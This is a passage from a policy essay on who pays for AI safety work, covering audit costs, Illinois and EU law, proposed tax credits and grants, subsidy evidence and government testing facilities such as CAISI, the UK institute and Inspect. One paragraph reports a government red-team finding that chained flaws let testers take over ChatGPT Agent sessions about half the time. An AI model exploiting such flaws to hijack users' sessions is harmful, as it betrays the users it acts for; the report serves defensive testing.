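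If the small firm keeps a tenth of its sales as profit, it earns $200,000 a year, half the cost of the documentation and quality management. Even if it paid once and the work lasted five years, the cost would average about 40% of its profit each year. A firm of this kind could face that cost. The Future Society took its figure from European Commission estimates of €20,000 to €30,000 for documenting a downstream product that the Act classes as high-risk, and about €330,000 for a quality management system.

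Most small firms would not have to pay this cost, because the high-risk category covers only particular uses, such as screening job applicants. A firm that already has a quality management system would also pay less. But a start-up choosing between two products might reasonably avoid the high-risk one, and would then spend nothing on its safety because it would never build it. Whether that is a loss depends on how useful and how dangerous the product would have been.

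### What the largest developers are short of

A company that can spend a billion dollars on training a model can pay for an audit. *Sovereign by necessity?* predicts that single training runs for large frontier models will cost more than that by 2027. If such a company does too little testing, it is more likely because it is short of time, computing power and suitable people, or because it isn't rewarded for preventing harm to outsiders.

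Delay can cost far more than the test that causes it. If a new model would add 10% to the sales of the $20 billion developer, each month of waiting would postpone about $167 million of revenue. The company might recover some of that later, but probably not if customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime. A free audit would save the company at most $5 million.

Computing power is scarce even for companies with plenty of cash. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites estimates that research and development made up about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and about 60% of Anthropic's. It also calculates from Anthropic's figures that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users.

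Any extra processors for safety research have to come from one of those groups. In the paper's model, the best choice depends on how much of the company's computing power research already uses. For the safety budget it considers, once that share passes 64%, research should give up any computing power that customers could use. Anthropic's figures for early 2026 suggest a share above that level, but they combine research with free users and internal use, so the true share could be lower. The paper concludes that extra computing power for safety should come from slowing work on capabilities, since paying customers already face limits on what they can use. A company racing its competitors may find that delay harder to accept than a financial expense.

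In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, meaning they could stop casual hackers but were only starting to cope with organised criminals and insiders. This was a personal judgement, since companies do not publish their levels. Most of the obstacles Thiergart listed were not financial. American security clearances take too long for the industry, and many of the engineers are not American citizens. Separating information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make researchers much less productive, and few of them want to move to a remote data centre in the desert.

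Nevo adds that a company may have little reason to solve these problems. If a foreign government hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Nevo also thinks the United States would need years to protect its AI systems from hostile states, even if it decided tomorrow that its safety depended on doing so. That supports public work on the technology before anyone needs it, but it has little to do with whether a developer can afford the cost.

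### How the law decides who pays

A legal duty can turn optional safety work into a fixed cost of staying in business. Illinois did this on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed Senate Bill 315. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that affiliates' revenue also counts, so a large group cannot avoid those duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

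These large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and check whether it has complied with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that similar laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

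The revenue threshold keeps the cost of an audit small relative to revenue. A company just above the threshold would pay 0.2% of its revenue for a $1 million audit. But the threshold also exempts a young company that trains a very capable model and earns little from it. Such a company might struggle to afford an audit on its own.

Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists other requirements in the law. A developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year, prepare a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The framework is close to a pure fixed cost, while the cost of the transparency reports grows with the number of releases. Since the Illinois law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, a developer can probably reuse much of the paperwork.

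The supply of auditors may again matter more than money. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the state House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which suggests they did not consider the cost prohibitive. If Didech is wrong about the supply of auditors, audits will probably cost more than current estimates.

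The European Union limits fixed costs partly by requiring the most work from only some developers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The chapter on safety and security applies only to providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Following the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show in some other way that it meets the binding legal duties underlying the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing those duties in August 2026.

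The AI Act also makes some of the work cheaper for small firms. As adopted in 2024, it lets small and medium-sized companies submit simpler technical documentation for high-risk systems and requires assessment bodies to charge them lower fees. The smallest firms may also use a simpler quality management system. These provisions target the costs that looked worst for the $2 million company, but they save money by requiring less work. Simpler documentation is a clear gain if the full version was mostly paperwork, but a firm may miss a real danger that it would have found by completing the full version.

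Legal duties also change what a subsidy can achieve. Before 2028, a grant might persuade a large developer to have an audit it would otherwise skip, but from 2028 it would mostly pay for an audit the law already required.

### What developers spend on safety

Outsiders know little about how much AI companies spend on safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel claim in *Racing to Safety* that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety, but that range is too wide to be much use. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in 2024. If twenty times as much went to capability as to safety, safety would have received about $240 million. At two hundred times, it would have received about $25 million, which would still pay for several continuous audits.

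Headcounts give a similarly rough picture. The opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compares the companies' investment in safety roles to a rounding error. The estimate depends on which jobs count as safety, because some work, such as training a model not to insult customers, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

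Another approach is to count publications. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* measures the share of companies' published research that concerns safety, but calls the link between this share and the companies' real priorities "dubious". A company might publish its safety research and keep its capability research secret, which would make it look more careful than it is. A company might also do a lot of security work that it cannot safely describe.

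Companies' written safety policies are easier to count than their safety spending. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Writing such a framework costs little compared with carrying it out.

The nearest thing to a comparison across companies is a set of safety grades, which do not closely follow company size. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the French developer Mistral came last, which fits the idea that small companies cannot afford safety work. But xAI also failed, falling from fourth place to seventh, although investors had valued it at $80 billion the year before. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the world's largest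 AI companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Those companies can afford every test and audit priced here, so lower prices would probably not have stopped them from weakening their commitments.

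## Grants and tax credits for safety work

A grant of $250,000 would be enough to get the two-hundred-person company to build its $4 million laboratory, but no official knows that figure, and the company has an incentive to ask for more. *Investment Subsidies Effectiveness* (Chinetti, 2022), a study of grants to firms in southern Italy, traces the problem of additionality to this lack of information, since a government that knew the smallest grant each project needed would waste almost nothing. Governments that don't know this have to pay by a general rule, and some rules waste far more than others.

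### Four ways to pay for a laboratory

An up-front grant of either $250,000 or $1 million would get the laboratory built. Neither would change the price of a fourth round of testing, so the company would stop after three either way.

A matching grant covers a percentage of what the company spends. If the government pays half, the laboratory costs the company $2 million and each round $250,000, so the company also runs the fourth round, which is worth $375,000 to it. The government's half comes to $3 million. A cap on the grant weakens the incentive to spend more. The scheme Chinetti studied in Campania paid up to half the cost of a project's equipment and other assets, with a maximum of €200,000. At the 50% rate, a firm planning to spend €300,000 would pay 50 cents of the next euro, while a firm planning to spend €500,000 would pay all of it.

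A 25% tax credit on all safety spending works like a small matching grant paid after the company has spent the money. It lowers the net cost of the laboratory to $3 million and of each round to $375,000, so the fourth round just breaks even. If the company runs all four rounds, it spends $6 million and claims $1.5 million in credits.

A 25% credit on spending increases alone is worth the same in the first year, because the company spent nothing on testing before. In the second year the laboratory is already built, so the company pays only for rounds of testing. Its spending drops to $1.5 million, far below the first year's, and it gets no credit. This design suits a firm whose spending rises steadily, but spending on a laboratory jumps once and then falls.

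| Support | Cost of starting | Cost of one more round | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front grant | Lower | Unchanged | Before the work |
| Matching grant | Lower | Lower, up to any ceiling | Often in stages, as the firm spends |
| Credit on all spending | Lower | Lower | After the tax year ends |
| Credit on increases | Lower in the first year | Lower only above the baseline | After the tax year ends |

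A grant meant to be paid before the work starts can still take years to arrive. Campania's government published its call for projects in April 2009, took applications until October, and paid the winners during 2014. It excluded about 1,350 of the 2,174 applicants for incomplete paperwork. Chinetti thinks the delay did little harm, because many of the firms wanted websites and business software that were still useful five years later. A grant to test a particular AI model would come too late to be useful after a delay that long.

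Every firm that meets the conditions can claim a tax credit without competing for it. But the company must have the full $4 million before it receives the credit. If it has only $3.2 million, it can't build the laboratory unless someone will lend against the $1 million credit it expects next year.

A non-refundable tax credit of $1 million may be worth much less than that to a company that is losing money, because the credit can only reduce a tax bill to zero and the company has little or no bill to reduce. Tax authorities often let companies save unused credits for later. If the company first makes a taxable profit in five years and has to pay investors 15% a year for its money, the credit is worth about $500,000 today. It is worth nothing if the company fails before then. A rival laboratory inside a large profitable group could use the same credit at once.

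Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* mentions that the government could fix this by making the credit refundable, which means paying the unused part in cash, or by letting the company transfer or trade it. Buyers will want a discount, so part of a transferable credit's value goes to a profitable company that did no safety work. Refunds avoid that loss, but they also pay cash to anyone who exaggerates a claim.

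### The 25% credit proposed in 2025

Haykel was explaining a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In March 2025, Axios reported that ARI wanted Republicans to include the tax credit in that year's budget reconciliation package, which the Senate could pass by simple majority. Republicans had almost no interest in new rules on AI, and a tax break seemed more likely to win their support.

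ARI cites OpenAI as an example of what it wants to correct. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to a new team working on severe risks, then disbanded the team less than a year later. Haykel says developers spend far more on capability than on safety, and presents the credit as a way to give developers some of the public's gain from safety research.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a credit for developers that spend more than they did the previous year, publish their findings (with sensitive details removed), and maintain a public policy on how they manage the risks of their models. The US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would administer the credit. It would expire after ten years, which gives firms time to plan an investment and Congress a date to check whether the credit worked.

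The memo offers a credit worth 25% of a firm's "qualifying investments", provided those investments exceed the previous year's. The credit covers all qualifying spending, not just the increase, as Haykel's example shows. A fictional developer called Matrix has $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying spending, and it gets 25% of the whole $40 million, or $10 million.

If a developer raises its safety spending from $40 million to $50 million, a 25% tax credit is worth $12.5 million when it applies to total safety spending and $2.5 million when it applies only to the increase. If the credit caused the entire increase, the public would pay $1.25 for each extra dollar of safety work with a credit on total spending and 25 cents with a credit on the increase. If half the increase would have happened anyway, those costs would double.

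A second ambiguity in Haykel's example could matter as much. He calls the $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. A $10 million credit would cut Matrix's tax bill by the full $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income from the 21% federal corporate tax would cut it by only $2.1 million, about 5% of what Matrix spent. ARI uses the word "credit" throughout, so it probably means the larger sum, but legislators would have to specify in a bill whether they meant a credit or an exemption.

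The publication condition makes the credit less attractive for research that gives a company an advantage over its rivals. Suppose a $4 million project would qualify for a $1 million credit, but publishing the results would destroy a lead worth $2 million. The company would keep the results secret and forgo the credit. It would instead claim the credit for work it had little reason to hide. This is useful because firms are most likely to neglect work with little commercial value to protect.

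The public safety policy looks like a weaker condition. Haykel wants it to include security protocols, plans for responding to incidents, and statements of what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such policies, by Haykel's account, so the condition would have required little of them. Neither he nor the memo makes the credit depend on the developer keeping the promises in its policy. A developer could weaken its commitments, as the Future of Life Institute found the largest companies had done, and still claim the credit as long as the document had the required parts.

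### Beating last year

The entry condition creates a cliff. A developer that spent $40 million last year gets nothing if it spends $40 million again, but gets $10 million if it spends one dollar more. A developer that had planned to cut its budget to $32 million would gain by finding just over $8 million of additional qualifying work, even if the work was useless. One that had planned to cut to $28 million would have to spend over $12 million more to get $10 million, so it might make the cut anyway.

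After that, each year's spending becomes the next year's baseline. The table shows total payments over ten years to four developers, under ARI's rule and under a credit on increases only. Each developer spent $40 million in the year before the credit began. Extra safety spending means spending above a steady $40 million a year.

| Spending over ten years | Extra safety spending | Credit under ARI's rule | Credit on increases only |
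|---|---|---|---|
| Steady $40 million | None | None | None |
| $100,000 more each year | $5.5 million | $101.4 million | $0.25 million |
| $30 million and $50 million in alternate years | None | $62.5 million | $25 million |
| Rises to $50 million and stays there | $100 million | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |

The developer that does by far the most extra work receives one-eighth as much from the government as the one that adds a token $100,000 a year. It qualifies once, then fails the test for nine years because it maintains its large programme rather than expanding it. The third developer does no extra work and collects $62.5 million by bunching its bills. Ordinary inflation would also let many steady programmes pass the test.

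Restricting the credit to increases in spending removes the absurd payments but leaves very little incentive. An extra dollar of spending this year earns the firm 25 cents of credit, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents if spending is still growing. At an interest rate of 10%, that later loss is equivalent to losing about 23 cents today, so a credit with a headline rate of 25% gives the firm roughly two cents per extra dollar spent.

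A fixed baseline, such as average spending over the three years before the law, would restore the full credit of 25 cents per extra dollar. The fourth developer would then receive $25 million for its $100 million of extra work. But start-ups have no past spending to average, and a fast-growing company soon spends so much more than its baseline that nearly all its spending counts as extra.

Fast growth is a problem for every version. A developer could double its research budget from $1 billion to $2 billion while raising safety spending from $40 million to $44 million. Safety's share of the budget would fall from 4% to 2.2%, but under ARI's rule the company would receive $11 million. A test based on safety's share of total research would detect the decline, but it would also penalise a company that maintained its safety work while expanding its other research.

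### Credits that the government can take back

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel start from the same imbalance between safety and capability spending but propose a wider scheme. In a 2026 article, they combine a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for people who buy secure AI products, and a rule that recaptures tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They think this can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which matters in a country whose government believes it is racing China.

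The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the 2025 draft, describes how the parts would fit together. Firms would claim benefits for spending that an official can verify, such as adversarial testing, alignment research (making systems behave as intended) and training staff in secure design. If a company's AI later caused a significant safety failure, the government would take the benefits back. It would also add a tax surcharge for preventable harm, and the money would fund independent research and safety benchmarks.

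Recapture fixes one weakness of an ordinary credit, which pays for effort regardless of the result. A developer that expects to lose its credits after an accident has a reason to make the subsidised work succeed. But the penalty is small compared with the danger. A company that has collected $12.5 million a year for four years has $50 million to lose, whether its model causes $60 million of damage or $6 billion. A reckless company that never claimed the credit has nothing to give back, and a bankrupt company can't repay what it claimed. The surcharge would therefore be the main penalty on the worst offenders. Recapture and the surcharge are both flawed as sources of research money because they raise the most after something has gone wrong.

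The incentive for buyers is modeled on tax breaks for efficient appliances and electric cars. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests that a business choosing between two AI suppliers might get a 10% credit on its use of the certified one. Unlike a research credit, this credit grows with the supplier's sales, so it raises the private gain from safety on every dollar sold and helps more firms break even on a laboratory.

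The credit would be an expensive way to do so. In the $1 billion market of the earlier example, a 10% credit would cost the public up to $100 million a year, enough for 25 of the $4 million laboratories. It could also raise total harm by making certified AI cheaper and therefore more heavily used. Arbel proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year, in response to the objection that nobody yet knows what to certify. He also claims that the credit would affect foreign developers, since they would want their products to qualify in the American market.

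Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit and other incentives to develop treatments for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of these drugs in the following decades. That record does not isolate the effect of the tax credit, because the Act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales. A new drug also has patients who will pay for it and a regulator who decides whether it works. Narotzki notes that AI safety spending has no such clear endpoint. Eyal and Arbel responded in the draft that waiting for perfect measurements would favour capability work, so the tax authority should begin with broad categories and refine them later.

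### A grant programme still in committee

Representative Kevin Kiley introduced H.R. 6402, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025), in Congress on 3 December 2025. The bill would require the National Academy of Sciences to set up a grant programme for "safe AI models and safe AI research", guided by principles that the Academy would draw up after consulting industry, universities and the public.

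The bill does not authorise a specific sum. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Academy would have to send two congressional committees a detailed proposal, a budget and a request for funding. The proposal would have to identify the areas that need research and explain how the Academy would choose recipients and judge whether they had achieved what they promised. The bill does not specify whether companies could apply, whether they would have to match the money, or whether a grant could cover a building as well as a project. It is therefore unclear whether the grants would lower any firm's fixed costs.

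On 1 September 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 6402 (119th) Passage Likelihood* listed the bill as in committee, where it had been since its introduction. Kiley had introduced a bill with the same title in October 2023 with the Democrat Sylvia Garcia. According to LegiScan's *US HB6088*, the 2023 bill went to the same House committee. The current bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 2027. Even if the bill passes, the Academy would have a year to write its proposal, and Congress would then have to approve the funding.

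### Do subsidised firms invest more?

No one has yet tested a subsidy for AI safety work on real companies. The nearest evidence comes from general subsidies for research and investment, which governments have paid for decades and economists have studied closely. The effects of these subsidies are hard to measure because firms that win them differ from firms that don't. A well-run company may write a good application and also invest heavily whether or not it gets the grant.

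Italy's Law 488 programme offers a way round this problem. Between 1996 and 2007 the government ranked investment projects in poorer areas by a numerical score and funded them in order until the money ran out. Firms could not know in advance where the cutoff would fall. *Granting more bang for the buck* (Cingano, Palomba and colleagues, 2023) uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which were alike except that one group got the subsidy.

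The subsidy raised investment by about 39% over three years. The estimate depends on how the economists fit the curve on each side of the cutoff, and one of their alternatives implies 32%. Either way, the programme paid for a good deal of investment that would not have happened without it. The scoring may have helped, because firms earned points for putting in more of their own capital and for requesting less than the maximum subsidy, so a firm that asked for more than it needed risked getting nothing. A funder could score applications the same way to find out how little the two-hundred-person company would accept.

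The subsidy raised investment by roughly 80% at firms below the median size of about 11 employees, and by roughly 20% at firms above it. But firms with 50 or more employees invested about €2.50 for each euro of subsidy, while smaller firms invested only the euro they received. The percentage increase was larger at small firms partly because they had invested so little before and received far more subsidy per worker.

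With only three years of data, investment that firms made early can look like extra investment. Cingano and colleagues report that an earlier study of Law 488, by Raffaello Bronzini and Guido de Blasio, found more investment for two years and less afterwards, and concluded that firms had brought forward what they already planned. Cingano and colleagues' own study has a stronger design. They find that the gain in employment lasted at least six years, which a change of timing alone would not explain, but their investment figures cover only three years. For safety work, bringing a project forward might be worth paying for anyway if it meant testing a model before its release.

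Chinetti's study of Campania compared 232 winning firms with 313 unsuccessful applicants, before and after the grants. The winners invested about €51,000 more in innovative assets, one and a half times their average before the programme. The average grant was about €80,000, so this does not show that each euro of grant added a full euro of investment. To avoid paying for investments firms already planned, the region accepted only new projects and barred firms from combining the grant with other public aid. Even so, only the medium-sized and larger firms in the programme clearly invested more.

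Research subsidies in another Italian region had the opposite pattern. According to Cingano and colleagues, a 2014 study by Bronzini and Eleonora Iachini found that small firms increased their investment, while large firms cut their own spending by as much as they received. Some of this conflict comes from different definitions of firm size. Campania's programme was for small and medium-sized firms, so its "medium-large" firms might count as small elsewhere. Cingano and colleagues also dropped the largest 1% of firms, those with around 5,000 employees, from their main sample because they could not find reliable matches for them. The Italian results therefore provide little evidence about how a company the size of Google would respond to a subsidy.

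British tax relief shows more clearly what happens when research gets cheaper. In 2008 the government doubled the asset limit for its more generous relief, so firms with up to £86 million of assets counted as small or medium-sized, according to NBER's *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, used that limit as the cutoff for comparing firms. The relief increased research and patenting, with effects that lasted up to seven years. It also made other firms working on similar technology more innovative.

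In a 2016 version of the study, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated that a 1% fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 2.6%. If safety research responded as strongly, a 25% credit would roughly double it. Frontier developers would probably respond less, because the effect came mainly from firms that were short of finance. The estimate is much more encouraging for a two-hundred-person company, provided it receives the credit in cash.

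All these studies measure investment, jobs, productivity or patents. More research on a new product is a success by those measures even if the product is dangerous. Subsidies for workplace safety are a closer comparison, because researchers can count injuries.

### Relabelling capability work

Companies can also raise their reported research without doing more, by relabelling existing projects. The American Economic Association's *Innovation output* (2023) describes this as a long-standing worry about research tax breaks. The British results are reassuring because patents rose along with spending, and relabelling a project produces no new inventions.

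Results were worse in China, where the government gave large tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold share of sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found a large rise in reported research but estimated that 24.2% of the reported total was relabelled. Chen and colleagues explained in an earlier summary that some firms had recorded administrative expenses as research.

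The same share of relabelling would defeat ARI's test. If a developer actually spent $40 million on safety last year and reports $50 million this year, but 24.2% of the reported amount went to other work, its real safety spending has fallen to $37.9 million, and it would still collect $12.5 million.

Firms may find it easier to inflate their spending on safety than on other research. ARI's eight qualifying areas include data privacy, robustness and "human-AI collaboration", all of which a developer would work on for commercial reasons. A firm could classify making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably as either alignment research or product development. Arbel concedes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a better score does not prove that anyone did safety work.

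Arbel replies that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to build an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into it, especially with their reputations at risk. This is persuasive about diversion, but a company can also cut its tax bill without diverting anything, simply by relabeling capability work it was already going to do as safety work. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen's other safeguard, independent attestation and audit of claims, addresses relabeling more directly, although it adds to the cost of claiming.

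A narrower tax credit would be easier to police. It could cover only expenses that are hard to confuse with product development, such as outside auditors' fees, the wages of participants in uplift trials and rent for biology laboratories. It would exclude researchers' salaries and computing power, which make up most of the spending but are easily confused with product development. Such a credit would miss much valuable research, but the government would know that it was paying for safety work.

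The Chinese study also gives some support to ARI's use of a threshold, since Chen and colleagues found in simulations that a threshold worked better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was common. However, a firm with a large, steady programme could keep qualifying under China's threshold, which was a share of sales, but not under ARI's, which is the firm's own spending in the previous year.

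### Why taxpayers should pay at all

The most obvious objection is that the companies are rich. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* attacks public support for the industry in general, including tax breaks for data centres and a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres. It does not discuss safety credits, but the same criticism would apply to a credit that large developers could claim for work they would do anyway.

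Arbel accepts that the companies have plenty of money but says a tax credit can still change how they spend it. Drug companies were also rich in 1983, and the orphan drug credit redirected the next dollar they spent. A safety credit would do the same when a research director decides where to put the next team of engineers.

Whether a tax credit shifts a team to safety work depends on how close the decision was. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and could earn the company $15 million by improving the model or $8 million by making it safer. Without a credit, capability work gains $5 million and safety work loses $2 million. A 25% credit turns that loss into a gain of $500,000, but the company still earns more from capability work. It would do both if it could hire a second team as easily as the first, but good engineers and processors are scarce. The larger the rewards for capability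 work, which Eyal-Cohen and Arbel call immense, the less likely a 25% credit is to change the decision.

Another objection to subsidies is that firms should pay for the harm they cause. Most people want a factory that poisons a river to pay for the damage, and would be annoyed if the government bought its filters. Making a firm pay for the damage its product does will also lead it to take more care, and perhaps to sell less of the product if it remains dangerous. A subsidy for safety work gives the firm no such reason to sell less, and by making the business more profitable, it may attract companies that would otherwise have stayed out. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* adds that subsidising a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals can make everyone less safe.

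Eyal-Cohen and Arbel partly agree, which is why their draft included surcharges modelled on pollution taxes. The polluter-pays principle is strongest as an objection to subsidies for precautions that protect people from the firm's own model. It applies less to grants for research that other firms will copy, because charging firms for harm doesn't reward a developer for giving its rivals a better safety method.

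The remaining defence of credits is political. Arbel argues that Washington will not pass mandates, that incentives cost little and "foreclose nothing", and that practices developed with public money could later help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. He may be right about mandates. But a ten-year credit gives companies an interest in keeping it, and they could tell Congress that a voluntary scheme already deals with safety. Under ARI's sunset clause, they would at least have to make that argument in public.

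## Public testing facilities, shared tools and computing power

A tax credit helps each firm pay for its own laboratory. A government could instead build one laboratory for several firms to share, so that each doesn't have to buy the same equipment. Whether that helps a particular firm depends on practical matters, such as whether it can use the laboratory before its release date and how much preparation its staff must do.

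### How a firm uses a shared laboratory

Suppose a government opens a biology laboratory and agrees to run the bench study for the two-hundred-person company. They first sign an agreement on confidentiality and the use of the results. The company then gives the testers access to its unreleased model, preferably by remote connection so that the weights stay on its own servers. The testers may also ask for a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a question could still be capable of answering it. They recruit participants, run the study and send the company a report.

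The company avoids the $4 million laboratory and most of the $500,000 it would have spent on each round of testing. It still needs people to prepare the special version of the model, answer the testers' questions and interpret the report. If two engineers and a biologist, each costing $300,000 a year, spent two months on this, the company would pay $150,000, and it would pay again for the next model. The company also bears the cost of any new safeguards or delay.

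Other kinds of facility divide the work differently.

| Facility | Main users | What the user hands over | What the user gets | What the user still pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluator | Frontier developers | Access to a model, often with weakened safeguards | Findings about dangerous abilities and security flaws | Staff time, fixes and any delay |
| Open-source test software | Anyone | Nothing | Code and ready-made tests | Computing power, and people to choose and interpret tests |
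| EU testing facility | Mostly smaller firms with a nearly finished product | The product | Trials in realistic conditions | Part of the fee, staff time and changes to the product |
| Regulatory sandbox | Firms preparing a product for the market | Technical details and a testing plan | Legal guidance and a written report | Most of the testing, and any damage the product does |
| Donated computing power | Mostly outside researchers | Depends on the programme | Processor time | Salaries |

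### The American evaluator

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so the total rose to five developers.

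By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre can also test models after release. NIST does not give the length or depth of these evaluations, so they could include quick checks as well as long studies.

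In September 2025, OpenAI gave an example of how a developer benefits from outside testing. American testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. By combining the flaws with another kind of attack, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The fix was cheap once the testers had found the problem, and OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to make it.

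The five developers don't need help paying for tests, and access to classified information is probably more valuable to them. A government biologist with a security clearance may know which steps in making a weapon real attackers have failed at, and a company can't buy that knowledge. This is a good reason to have a public evaluator, but it is separate from lowering fixed costs. The two-hundred-person company, which is not among the five, would gain more from free testing.

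The centre would struggle to serve many more firms. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre gets $10 million a year. If it had carried out 40 evaluations in a single year and spent its whole budget on them, each would have cost $250,000, less than the $300,000 to $600,000 that *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for the most basic kind of outside audit.

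The centre has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute has been acting director since then. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has stopped publishing its research. A company would be unwise to close its own laboratory and count on the centre always being available. This unreliability makes the public facility less valuable, but it also makes crowding out less likely.

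### The British evaluator

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money. AP puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the institute's, which implies that the institute gets roughly $80 million a year. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the extra £120 million that the government announced in October 2026 will pay for the institute's testing, research and technical standards.

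That month the institute was also evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* points out that Britain has no major AI developer of its own. British taxpayers are therefore paying to test mostly foreign products. This is a reasonable way to protect people in Britain, who could suffer from a dangerous model wherever its developer is based, but a weaker way to help British firms with their costs.

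The institute also covers only some kinds of safety. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A small company will therefore have to look elsewhere to find out whether its recruitment software treats women unfairly.

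It is hard to say how much testing either institute adds. Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security observes that frontier companies already run many complex biosecurity evaluations, an approach it describes as costly. It advises the American centre to start with the worst outcomes, identify the AI abilities that could cause them, and build rigorous tests for those abilities. Repeating the companies' tests would provide a useful check on their honesty but little new knowledge, so a public tester adds most when it runs tests that companies cannot or would rather not run.

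### Inspect

Software is much easier to share than a laboratory, because one firm can use it without making another wait. The UK institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free in May 2024. Anyone can read the code, change it and use it in a commercial product.

A test in Inspect has three parts: a set of questions or tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a scorer. The procedure may let the model run commands or browse the web in a sealed-off computer. The scorer might check for an exact answer or have another model grade the attempt. To run the same test on a different developer's model, the user mostly needs to change one setting. Without shared software, each firm would build its own connections to models, sealed-off computer and scoring system.

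*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, the source of the earlier prices for ready-made tests, describes a public collection built on Inspect. The collection had more than 70 tests by 2025, many from volunteers. The maintainers had to check contributors' work, find out why some tests gave different results from the original papers, and fix code when the software it relied on changed. Free tools therefore also have a recurring cost, which falls on whoever maintains them.

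Expert organisations such as METR and Epoch AI use Inspect. METR, a non-profit research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had built its own testing software, Vivaria, but switched to Inspect for the version of its measurements published in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also runs tests with Inspect. METR's switch is particularly informative because it had already paid to build an alternative and still preferred the shared tool.

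These are specialists, however, so their choices are weak evidence of what a software company with eight employees would do. A company that small may have nobody who can tell whether a score of 71% is worrying. A download also does not show that a firm ran a test, let alone changed a product because of the result.

### Singapore's tools

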